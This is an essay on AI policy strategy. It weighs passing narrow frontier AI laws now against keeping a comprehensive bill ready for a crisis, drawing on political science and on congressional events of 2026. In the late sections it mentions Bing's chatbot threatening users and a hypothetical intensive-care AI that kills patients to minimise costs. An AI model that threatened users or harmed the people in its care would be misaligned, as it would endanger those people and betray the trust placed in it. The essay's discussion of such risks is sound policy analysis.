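# Passing narrow AI laws now or holding comprehensive bills for a crisis

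## The choice and the terms needed to follow it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. People who want the United States Congress to regulate these models disagree about what the law should contain and when to press for it. Some would pass any limited measure that can get enough votes this session. Others would keep an ambitious bill ready until a shock, most likely an accident or an attack involving AI, makes it possible to pass. The disagreement about timing is largely about whether small laws lead to larger ones or make them harder to pass, and whether Congress would respond to a disaster with the right law, or any law, in time to matter.

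A bill to protect whistleblowers in AI companies is an example of a narrow law, which does one limited thing and leaves the larger question of control open. Ordinary whistleblower laws cover employees who report violations of the law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount this episode in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and urge Congress to widen the proposals already before it. Such a law would help regulators and the public learn more about what happens inside the companies, but it would not give anyone the power to make a company test or withdraw a model.

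A comprehensive bill, by contrast, sets up a full system of duties, testing and enforcement, along with the power to stop a frontier AI model. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that comes close. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others), let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

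Narrow and comprehensive bills differ only in degree, and sponsors can take a narrow bill out of a comprehensive one. For example, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported in July that the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone proposal for audits and transparency reports, came out of the broader Great American AI Act.

### How a bill gets through Congress

A bill becomes law when the House and Senate pass the same text and the president signs it. A two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a veto. Before either chamber votes, a committee normally holds a markup, a meeting where members debate and amend the text and decide whether to send it to the full chamber, but most bills never get one. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in September 2026 that his committee was "working hard" on a possible AI markup. "The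 question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" he added, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The answer to Cruz's question depends on how many votes a bill needs. Senators can go on debating a bill until 60 of the 100 vote to stop, so a contested bill needs 60 votes to reach the final vote, where a simple majority is enough. In 2026 a Republican bill therefore needed the votes of at least seven Democrats. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed a modest bill on data centres. It would have required utility regulators to consider charging large power customers for the grid upgrades they make necessary, but not to impose the charge. The House passed it 417–3. On 30 September it won 57 votes in the Senate and failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026).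 Husted had called it "the only game in town". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called it a fraud and wanted the charge to be mandatory. Democrats also knew that passing the bill might help Husted in a close race for re-election.

A senator can bypass the usual process by asking the chamber to pass a bill by unanimous consent, and the bill passes unless another senator objects. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried this on 29 September with a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were under imminent threat. Cruz objected, which ended the attempt, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White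 House* (2026). Warner had called the request "as pared down as possible", but a board with these powers goes well beyond what most people would call a narrow law.

Another route is to attach a measure to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass, usually the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has completed every year for more than six decades. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up an office to coordinate federal AI research, was part of the defence bill for 2021 and became law on 1 January of that year, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto. This route suits short provisions that face little opposition. A comprehensive bill is harder to pass this way because one contested part can put the bill it is attached to at risk.

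Congress often finishes the defence bill during the lame duck, the session between an election and the seating of the new members. Retiring and defeated members still vote, and the campaign no longer gives anyone a reason to deny a rival a success. The debate over data centres also advanced during a lame duck. On 9 November 2026, six days after the midterm elections, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, whose main purpose was to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. Greenwood (2026), in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*, noted that this was a procedural vote on a much wider bill. The Senate passed the bill 62–33 ten days later. The Senate's text would direct federal regulators to make large data centres pay for both their electricity and the grid upgrades needed to serve them (Edwards,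 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The president signed the bill on 3 December (White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*).

Democrats who had refused an optional charge in September thus saw the Senate adopt a mandatory one seven weeks later, with no disaster in between. This supports turning down weak bills, but probably only a little. Republicans got the faster permits they wanted in exchange, and most of the 25 votes against advancing the package came from Democrats. Data centres had also been an issue in races across the country. In frontier AI, leading Republicans want state law displaced in exchange, which many safety advocates would count as a loss.

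Bills that have not passed lapse when a two-year Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027. Anyone who keeps a bill in reserve therefore has to find sponsors for it in each new Congress, and previous sponsors may have retired or lost re-election.

### Three accounts of how policy changes

The dispute about timing draws on three works of political science, all written long before anyone proposed a law on frontier AI.

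Charles Lindblom's 1959 article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" compares two ways for an official to make policy. In the "root" method, the official ranks all the relevant values, lists every possible policy, works out the consequences of each and picks the best. Lindblom thought this impossible for complex problems, because nobody has the information or the time, and because people do not know how they would trade one value against another until they face a concrete choice. In the "branch" method, which Lindblom thought officials actually use, they compare a few options that differ only slightly from existing policy, choose one, watch the result and adjust. They judge a policy good if people with different aims can agree on it. Lindblom defended this method, known as incrementalism, on the grounds that small steps keep errors small and the result of each step is evidence for the next.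 Lindblom also acknowledged that officials who work this way may miss an excellent policy because no chain of small steps leads to it.

The case for passing narrow AI laws now assumes that mistakes are survivable and that further steps will follow. Some advocates doubt that mistakes are survivable because they fear an irreversible loss of control over AI. Others doubt that further steps will follow because they fear that a weak law will block a stronger one.

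John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport in the late 1970s. Kingdon explains why the government takes up an idea when it does by describing three processes, or "streams", that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that the government ought to fix, often because of a statistic, a crisis or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists spend years drafting, criticising and combining proposals, and those that last tend to be technically workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from organised interests.

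A large change can pass when the streams join during what Kingdon called a policy window: a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon used the term policy entrepreneurs for the advocates who join the streams. They have often had their solution for years and attach it to whatever problem has just caught people's attention. Windows close quickly, and the chance is lost if no proposal is ready in time. A window can close because attention moves on, key officials leave, or participants have passed something and feel that they have dealt with the matter.

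Kingdon's account of policy windows is the main theoretical support for holding a comprehensive bill ready. It is weaker support for waiting for a catastrophe than people sometimes suppose, because some windows open on a schedule, such as when a programme comes up for renewal, and others open when an election changes who holds power. Kingdon also agreed with Lindblom that proposals tend to develop by small adjustments, but held that the government's agenda can change suddenly. Reporters use "window" more loosely. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) uses it mainly to mean the days left before the midterms. In Kingdon's terms, the difficulty that September was political rather than a shortage of time. Alarm and draft bills were both plentiful, but the president was calling the issue a "hoax" and no bill had enough support.

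The third idea is the focusing event, one of the things that can open a window. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined it as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm in a place or a community, and reaches policymakers and the public at the same time. Officials and industry learn about a slow-moving problem before the public does and can shape the story. After an earthquake or an oil spill, everybody finds out together, which gives groups that want change an opening. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their political effects differed a great deal. Much depended on whether an organised community was ready to use the event to argue for a particular policy. Seismologists and engineers did this after earthquakes, but there was no comparably strong group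 of advocates after hurricanes.

Writers on AI often use "warning shot" to mean an AI incident serious enough to alarm people but small enough to leave time to act. A warning shot need not be a focusing event. If a company discovers dangerous behaviour in its own model and discloses it months later, officials have a reason for alarm, but the incident lacks the suddenness and shared moment of discovery that Birkland's mechanism requires.

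### Preemption, floors and ceilings

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted a statute requiring frontier AI developers to test their models, report incidents or obey an order to stop. The closest federal measure is the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September. Its text states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. General law on negligence, fraud and defective products still applies, and some states, including California, have passed their own AI statutes.

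Those state laws complicate the choice because federal law can override them, which is called preemption. A federal floor sets a minimum standard and lets states adopt stricter ones, while a federal ceiling bars stricter state rules. For example, if Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 30 days, a floor would let California require reports within three days. A ceiling would not, and any stricter rule California already had would no longer apply.

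Preemption can also cover more than the federal duties that come with it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the most far-reaching of the bipartisan AI safety bills before Congress in September. Their bill would make large developers publish frameworks that address catastrophic risk, and would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. When the draft came out in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Cruz treats some preemption as a condition of any deal. When he blocked Warner's bill, the senator said that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". A narrow federal law may therefore leave the country with less regulation than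 before, depending on a preemption clause unrelated to the law's advertised purpose.

### The positions

Supporters of passing narrow laws now argue that a modest law does some good at once and teaches legislators how to write the next one. Trahan told an audience in September that the House bill should "just be the start". *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that Americans have not agreed on what AI is or should be and need not settle everything at once. It would require frontier developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce the gravest risks, and makers of widely used language models to publish how they intend those models to behave. In exchange, states could not pass new laws aimed at AI in pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health for three years. That ban has a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or part of it on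 a set date unless the legislature renews it. The disclosure duties would be permanent. The proposal follows Lindblom's method but restricts the states in return, and whether that trade is fair depends on what the states would have done in those three years.

Holding means drafting and promoting a comprehensive bill but counting on a future crisis to pass it, instead of settling for a narrow law now. Its supporters believe that disclosure and whistleblower rules cannot prevent a catastrophe by themselves. If only a full system of control would be enough, and Congress will not pass one in ordinary times, it makes sense to have the text, sponsors and arguments ready before a crisis. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, largely followed this plan. The plan can work only if the crisis comes early enough, leaves people able to respond, and leads lawmakers to draw the lesson the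 bill's drafters intended.

Others would do both. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, co-sponsored Warner's bill and spoke for it on the Senate floor. He also told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe struck before the election, and should otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session. Procedure allows a senator to vote for incident reports one month and a licensing system the next. But staff, money and legislators' patience are limited, an advocate who praises a small bill may find it harder to explain why it is inadequate, and the small bill may contain a ceiling on regulation.

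A fourth group would pass nothing yet. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that legislators who rush will get the details wrong and that the errors will last, because businesses reorganise around a statute once it is in force and the people who administer compliance gain an interest in keeping it. Their example is the practice of tying duties to the computing power used to train a model. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act did this to reach only the very largest models, but they write that many more models than the drafters intended have already passed that threshold or soon will. They would leave most harms to the common law, the rules on matters such as negligence and defective products that judges develop case by case. Courts, however, mostly award damages after an injury. That is a reasonable way to learn about faulty chatbots, but it works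 poorly if the injury is too large for any company to pay for.

Dickinson and Frazier, like many who would hold out for a comprehensive bill, expect an early statute to last. Dickinson and Frazier fear that it will burden a useful technology, while those holding out fear that it will satisfy the demand for regulation without addressing the real danger. Political scientists would call this lock-in, the tendency of an enacted law to make a later, stronger law harder to pass, although Dickinson and Frazier worry at least as much that the law will be hard to repeal.

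Few people hold a pure version of any of these positions. The Center for AI Policy asked Congress to pass its bill immediately, even though it expected that passage would require a crisis. Dickinson and Frazier accept that federal law may be warranted where AI raises problems across state lines, provided the law is narrow, temporary and based on evidence. They suggest delaying enforcement until an agency has the expertise for it. Hyperdimensional calls for Congress to act now and the states to wait. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed her own comprehensive framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, which leaves room for a bargain if it is strong.

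## Why some advocates hold a comprehensive bill for a crisis

The case for holding a comprehensive bill rests on what legislators do after a shock. Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor who thinks the laws passed after financial crises are mostly bad, described how they come about in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014). Doing nothing becomes politically riskier as journalists and voters demand action and people begin to blame the government's delay for prolonging the harm. A legislator who wants re-election finds it easier to explain a vote for some bill than a vote to wait. Leaders therefore want to pass something quickly, while nobody is sure what went wrong. With no time to write a good law from scratch, Congress takes up proposals that advocates already have, much as Kingdon described.

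Romano's best example comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. One section, copied from a 1991 banking law, requires public companies to report on their internal financial controls and to have an auditor vouch for the report. A crisis appeals to advocates with a bill in reserve because a text that happens to be available can become law almost unchanged.

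gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a 2026 newsletter post about how AI advocates could prepare for a crisis, gives three more cases. The Treasury had a plan for rescuing banks before the panic of September 2008, and its short proposal set the terms of the negotiation over the Troubled Asset Relief Program. Surveillance proposals that had lacked political support went into the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A federal commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the SolarWinds hack, a breach of many government networks, became public. Congress drew on them for a law that makes operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents.

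These laws did not all pass within weeks, however.

| Shock | Law | Time until the president signed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | PATRIOT Act | 45 days |
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 8 months |
| Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Troubled Asset Relief Program | 18 days |
| Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled financial regulation | 22 months |
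| Disclosure of the SolarWinds hack, December 2020 | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | 15 months |

Congress moved fastest when it released money or gave existing agencies more power. Laws that created new regulatory duties took eight months to almost two years, which left time for lobbying and redrafting. A comprehensive AI bill would probably be similarly slow. A bill drafted in advance would still shape the negotiation, but rivals would have time to write their own.

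The SolarWinds case also poses a problem for advocates of holding a comprehensive bill. A serious breach and a long list of ready proposals led to an incident-reporting requirement, the kind of narrow law they consider inadequate. The government carried out roughly 80% of the commission's recommendations, but it took five years.

gabsherm concedes that the proposals in all three cases came through relationships inside government. Outsiders do sometimes manage it. Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, proposed a federal agency for consumer financial products in 2007, and the Dodd-Frank Act created one three years later. By then Warren was chairing the congressional panel that oversaw the bank rescue, so the idea had acquired an insider to promote it.

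### Who argues for this in AI policy

Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, explained the group's strategy in a 2025 appeal to donors. The Center wanted congressional staff to find its proposals familiar and serious, so that staff would turn to those proposals whenever Congress became willing to act. It did not count on its bill passing in any particular year. Green-Lowe thought slowly growing public support or a warning shot might motivate Congress.

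In Green-Lowe's view, advocates had already wasted one opportunity. In spring 2023, warnings from people such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alarmed Congress, but the AI safety movement had no concrete policy to offer and no political network to support one. Nobody can know whether a finished bill would have passed that spring. But Congress became alarmed without a disaster, so the episode better supports having a bill ready than relying on a catastrophe.

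The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), the first version of the bill, combined permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, new liability rules, a dedicated federal office and emergency powers. The group invited congressional offices to use all or part of the bill. A year later, with Republicans in control of Congress and the White House, the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a new version that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. A small federal office would check the audits and could block a model if it found them inadequate. A bill held in reserve evidently needs rewriting when political power changes hands, as well as when the technology changes.

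A bill held for a crisis also needs people to look after it, and they must be paid until the crisis comes, at a date no one knows. With an average of about six full-time staff, the Center had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. Green-Lowe took the repeated requests for advice from senior congressional staff as a sign that they would call again after a warning shot. But according to the same appeal to donors, the Center would have to close if it did not raise more money within 30 days.

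Others in AI policy plan for what they call a "February 2020" moment, named for the last weeks before the coronavirus pandemic dominated American politics. They argue that people who manage a crisis apply what they already know. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2008, had studied the Great Depression as an academic, and Anthony Fauci had decades of experience with epidemics when the pandemic began. They say every AI policy organisation should choose the one to three crises it thinks most likely and write a checklist of specific tasks and people to call for each. Staff should update the checklist at least twice a year and use it to find out which proposals and relationships they still lack. Preparation can also make a bad idea easier to carry out. Some of the officials who led the United States into Iraq in 2003 had wanted to remove its government well before the September 11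 attacks, in which Iraq had no part.

In March 2026 Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, made a similar argument about international agreements. It said that crises seldom produce new forms of governance and more often set existing plans in motion, so governments should draft "off-the-shelf" agreements in calm periods, when they can explore options without committing themselves. Chatham House says such an agreement will work only if governments settle its scope, main obligations and approach to enforcement in advance, if it is modular, so that negotiators can pick the parts that fit the crisis, and if established bodies can enforce it.

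Chatham House's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, to a group of refrigerants called hydrofluorocarbons. A US-led draft was ready years before governments agreed. This is good evidence for drafting early, but it does little to support waiting for a crisis, because no sudden disaster brought the governments together. They were also amending a treaty that already had working institutions, whereas Congress has no frontier AI statute to amend.

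In April 2026 a university student writing in The Progressive called for "prepared legislation on the shelf" for when a political window opens. The student also wanted the government to have legal authority in advance to shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis begins. Green-Lowe's bill contains similar emergency powers. Green-Lowe argues that without them, officials might lose days finding out what the law allows, or might overreact and nationalise the whole industry.

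The government could use emergency powers, such as the power to shut down an AI system, only if Congress had enacted them before the crisis. Green-Lowe estimates that the government would also need at least several months to hire experts, find out who owns advanced chips and set standards before it could enforce a pause on AI development. Holding a bill is therefore riskiest for the provisions that would matter most during an AI emergency. It makes more sense for permanent rules meant to prevent the next emergency.

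### Three different reasons to hold

Advocates give several reasons for holding, and the evidence for them is of uneven quality.

Advocates' most important argument for waiting is that Congress will pass a stronger law after a shock than before one. Romano (2024) tested part of this claim by comparing crisis years with other years, and found that Congress was significantly more likely to enact major financial legislation during financial crises (p = 0.013). Romano also found, in *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, that crisis-driven laws had a far greater regulatory impact than other important financial laws. But the Congresses that passed them tended to have more liberal members and larger, more cohesive House majorities, so some of the difference in impact may reflect who held power. If so, a closely divided Congress might pass much less after an AI disaster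 than these averages suggest.

Another reason is to save political capital, the goodwill and attention an advocate can call on. Green-Lowe used this argument to explain why the Center spent little time on moderate measures, such as funding voluntary standards or a public computing resource for academics. Other groups were better placed to promote these, and Congress would probably pass them when it took up the subject. But hardly anyone else in Washington was openly asking for mandatory safety rules.

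That is a sensible way for a small organisation to choose its work, but it does not show that advocates in general should withhold support from narrow laws. The Center itself endorsed about a dozen moderate bills. Green-Lowe complained that no other organisation was listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Green-Lowe thought this silence gave Congress the impression that experts did not consider the risk important. Unused political capital can also shrink, because congressional staff change jobs and forget people they have not heard from.

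Some advocates would wait because more will be known later about which rules work. That can justify delay, but it is a poor reason to count on a crisis, because just after a disaster Congress knows little about the cause and has little patience for finding out. Someone who mainly wants better evidence should hope for a law in a calm year. Advocates who hold a bill for a crisis benefit from later evidence only if they keep testing and revising their text while they wait.

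### Are laws made in crises any good?

Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, notes that scholars often describe American financial legislation as crisis-driven but draw opposite lessons. Some think crises explain why the laws are bad, and others think crises make useful reform possible. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, and Romano have argued opposite sides at length.

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, starts from the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. In his account, the financial industry therefore usually beats investors and the wider public. A crisis interrupts this because ambitious politicians and advocates become willing to take on the burden of organising the public. Coffee's examples include the securities laws of 1933 and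 1934, which followed the 1929 crash, but only after Senate hearings had stirred up public anger and Franklin Roosevelt had become president.

Once the public loses interest, according to Coffee, the industry regains its advantage. Regulators write weak rules and enforce them timidly, and Congress later cuts the law back. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve". *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) recounts that regulators never adopted the limits on incentive pay in finance that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told them to write. They also relaxed limits on banks' trading for their own profit, and Congress raised the threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The main laws of the 1930s had lasted about half a century before a comparable retreat. Coffee suggests that the public of 2010 had no clear villain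 and little understanding of systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. Reducing that risk also makes it harder to borrow, which is unpopular with almost everyone.

Romano accepts that major financial laws follow crises but thinks this makes the laws worse. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* argues that Congress acts when information is scarce, adopts ready-made solutions that often fit the problem badly, and then struggles to undo its mistakes because the American system has so many checks and balances. Congress copied the rule on internal controls from banking law, where it had existed for eleven years, but Romano found that nobody had analysed whether it would suit public companies of every size. Congress took another eight years to exempt the smallest firms from the audit requirement. Dodd-Frank called for 400 sets of rules, and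 agencies had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. The act also did not reform Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that Romano places at the centre of the crisis.

Romano would therefore give crisis laws a sunset clause of five or six years. Coffee objects that the industry would use the renewal to weaken the law, and that regulators and Congress usually correct excessive rules anyway. For example, the accounting regulator had begun to relax its internal-controls standard by 2006. Romano replies that these objections contradict each other, since a regulator under the industry's influence could hardly be trusted to remove only the bad parts of a law. Romano adds that labour unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby on financial regulation all the time, so business faces opposition between crises too.

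This last reply works better for ordinary investor protection than for systemic risk. Coffee had pointed out that even investors' usual representatives may side with the industry on systemic risk, because stricter rules can reduce lending and employment. Few organised groups will defend rules meant to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

Coffee and Romano each describe part of what happens to crisis laws, though they seem to disagree about whether such laws last. A duty written into a statute usually stays until Congress changes it, but rules that Congress leaves to an agency can weaken, or never be issued, without a vote. This distinction explains how a law can be hard to repeal but easy to weaken, although it is imperfect, since Congress itself raised the $50 billion threshold.

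Some of Romano's own evidence suggests that haste is not the main problem. Banking regulators negotiated the Basel II international capital standards from 1998 to 2004, with far more expertise than Congress and much less public pressure. Romano nevertheless argues that the standards helped to cause the 2008 crisis by encouraging banks around the world to hold the same mortgage assets. Romano's explanation is that finance changes quickly and firms adapt to each new rule in ways regulators cannot predict. If that is right, legislators would make serious mistakes about AI even with plenty of time, and a way to correct the law would matter at least as much as when Congress passed it.

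### What carries over to AI

Coffee's account fits AI fairly well. A handful of companies would bear most of the cost of regulation, while the whole population would share the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, according to Green-Lowe. Like systemic risk, catastrophic AI risk is technical and abstract, and regulation could delay products that people enjoy.

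The Center for AI Policy concentrated on Congress partly because Congress rarely repeals its own laws. Coffee's evidence from Dodd-Frank suggests this offers limited protection. The Center's bill would depend heavily on a small office's willingness to reject inadequate audits, and a later administration could staff that office with people who never rejected any. Drafters could write more of the duties into the statute, but those duties would be harder to correct when the technology changed. Advocates who hold a bill for a crisis therefore also need a plan to defend it after public attention fades.

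Support from both parties would probably help a comprehensive law last. Coffee thinks the European Union has kept more of its post-2008 rules because no single party can take control there and reverse them. Romano argues that because Dodd-Frank passed on a party-line vote, businesses had reason to expect that a change of power would alter how agencies carried it out.

Romano's worry about ignorance may be even more serious for AI than for finance. As Chatham House points out, private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, so legislators could struggle to establish the cause of a disaster. They might also pass a bill designed for a different kind of disaster. Audits of new frontier models, for example, would do little to stop attackers from using an older model that anyone can download. A modular bill would make it easier to choose suitable provisions,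 but legislators would still have to know which provisions were suitable.

Advocates can reduce this problem by studying, before a crisis, what each provision would do in a range of plausible incidents and what it would cost the companies it covers. They can do this whether or not they support a narrow law in the meantime.

Financial crises recur, and Congress has been able to legislate again after each one. The same may not be true of AI. Congress could not try again after an irreversible loss of control over AI, so holding a comprehensive bill for a crisis is least reliable against the danger that many supporters of this strategy fear most.

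## How a crisis can fail to produce a usable window

Advocates who hold a comprehensive bill for a crisis need a usable window, meaning a policy window that opens in time, that people understand to be about AI, and that favours the remedy the advocates have ready. For a crisis to produce one, people have to recognise AI as the cause and draw a lesson that supports the bill. Congress then has to choose the bill over its rivals and act before attention fades.

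Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, doubts that a crisis will reliably produce a usable window for legislation. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, he recalls that German rearmament in the 1930s alarmed France into preparing for the wrong kind of attack. France finished the Maginot Line, a chain of forts suited to the kind of attack it had faced in the First World War, and in 1940 German motorised forces went around the forts.

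### Recognising AI as the cause

Leicht gives a reason to doubt a common assumption among people who count on a warning shot, that small AI accidents will come before large ones. If developers' safeguards stop ordinary criminals, the first serious misuse may come from a group with the skill and money to get past those safeguards, and the damage may be correspondingly large. Other harms may be too gradual to shock anyone. Consulting and software firms might hire slightly fewer people each year, with no single month bad enough to make the news. Near misses, such as a seller's last-minute refusal to ship a pathogen that an AI agent has ordered, rarely make national headlines.

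People can also read a near miss in opposite ways. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot ("Sydney") threatened several users. Some observers took this as evidence that developers could not control their systems. Others saw a bug that Microsoft would soon patch, and many people found it funny. Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible happened, someone who already thought the system safe can count the incident as further evidence of safety. Gwern compares this with industrial accidents, where investigators often find a long record of faults that staff had stopped worrying about because nothing bad followed.

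Near misses do sometimes change policy. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released negligible radiation and caused no immediate deaths. Still, about 140,000 people left the area, and federal regulators reformed operator training and emergency planning, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that compared several disasters to see which led to international agreements. A film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant had opened 12 days before the accident, so many people already had a story that made sense of it. An evacuation is also far more visible than a worrying test result inside an AI company.

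Even a disaster that kills thousands may not look like an AI disaster. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that controls equipment in intensive-care units and decides that killing the patients would minimise costs and suffering. The deaths come to light one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators establish what happened, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Some of those who accept the finding start debating end-of-life care instead of AI. The next such incident alarms people less because they have heard of something like it.

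Leicht expects similar trouble with the two disasters that AI safety advocates mention most, cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. A cyberattack that used AI might look like the work of an unusually capable gang. Congress would probably respond by tightening security rules for power companies and other infrastructure operators, which could be sensible but wouldn't cover frontier AI developers. The search for a pandemic's origin could take years. By then AI would have advanced much further, and the public would be glad to stop talking about the disease.

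The Option Space's cases support the claim that a clear cause helps. Radiation from the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 reached monitors in Sweden within two days, and governments agreed on two binding conventions on nuclear accidents within five months. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, and governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement with no direct enforcement authority. But the cases also differed in other ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed in 1986, with the Soviet Union as a member and staff who knew how to draft treaties. The Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 had an equally clear cause and the same official severity rating as Chernobyl, yet it led only to a non-binding action plan.

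### Drawing the lesson the bill needs

A shock that everyone blames on AI may still involve a different harm from the one a prepared bill addresses. Leicht suggests that a faked video of a senior official could cause a stock-market panic well before any model helps to build a weapon. Congress might then regulate social media platforms. A wave of layoffs would bring in unions, employers and labour economists, some of whom would regard today's AI policy specialists as part of the problem. Developers also have the strongest incentives to prevent the worst harms, so the harm that occurs may be a comparatively minor one that nobody had prepared for.

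American gun laws are a good test of whether a shock with an obvious cause leads to a predictable remedy. In *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied more than 20,000 firearm bills and almost 3,200 enacted laws in state legislatures from 1990 to 2014. They counted shootings in which at least four people died, excluding those connected with gangs, drugs or other crime and those within families. They compared a state's gun legislation in the year after a shooting with its gun legislation in other years, allowing for national trends. Nobody can predict which state will have a mass shooting in a given year, so the difference is probably an effect of the shooting.

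A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills introduced in the state where it happened by about 15%. Republican-controlled legislatures introduced 50% more bills than in other years, and Democratic-controlled ones introduced 11% more, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*. Republican legislatures also enacted 120% more laws that made it easier to buy, own or carry a gun. The study found no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions.

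These legislators also had a remedy ready. They believed that armed citizens could stop an attacker, and a shooting gave them an occasion to act. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state allowed some school staff to carry guns, although the same law raised the minimum age for buying a rifle. An attack that used AI could likewise strengthen lawmakers who want the United States to build more powerful AI faster, for defence. Congress reacted to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 by spending more on science and education to catch up.

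Public pressure does not determine the outcome either. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) compares daily behaviour just before and after 44 public mass shootings between 2011 and 2021. The ten shootings with the most news coverage raised Google searches for "gun control" by 2.18 standard deviations and for "gun rights" by 1.86. Petition signatures and donations rose only on the gun-control side. Shootings with below-median coverage had almost no effect on searches, signatures or donations. Most of these shootings happened after the years Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin studied, so the two studies largely cover different events. Together, they still suggest that a shock can bring in money and signatures for one side while legislators do what the other side wants.

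One reason guns are a harder case than AI is that the parties had fixed positions on guns long before most of these shootings, and many Republicans treat gun rights as part of their identity. Party positions on frontier AI are less settled, which gives advocates more room to shape how people interpret a shock. Leicht thinks this room will shrink after the first big shock, because a later and more relevant disaster will change fewer minds once legislators have asked their staff what they think about AI, taken a position and passed a law.

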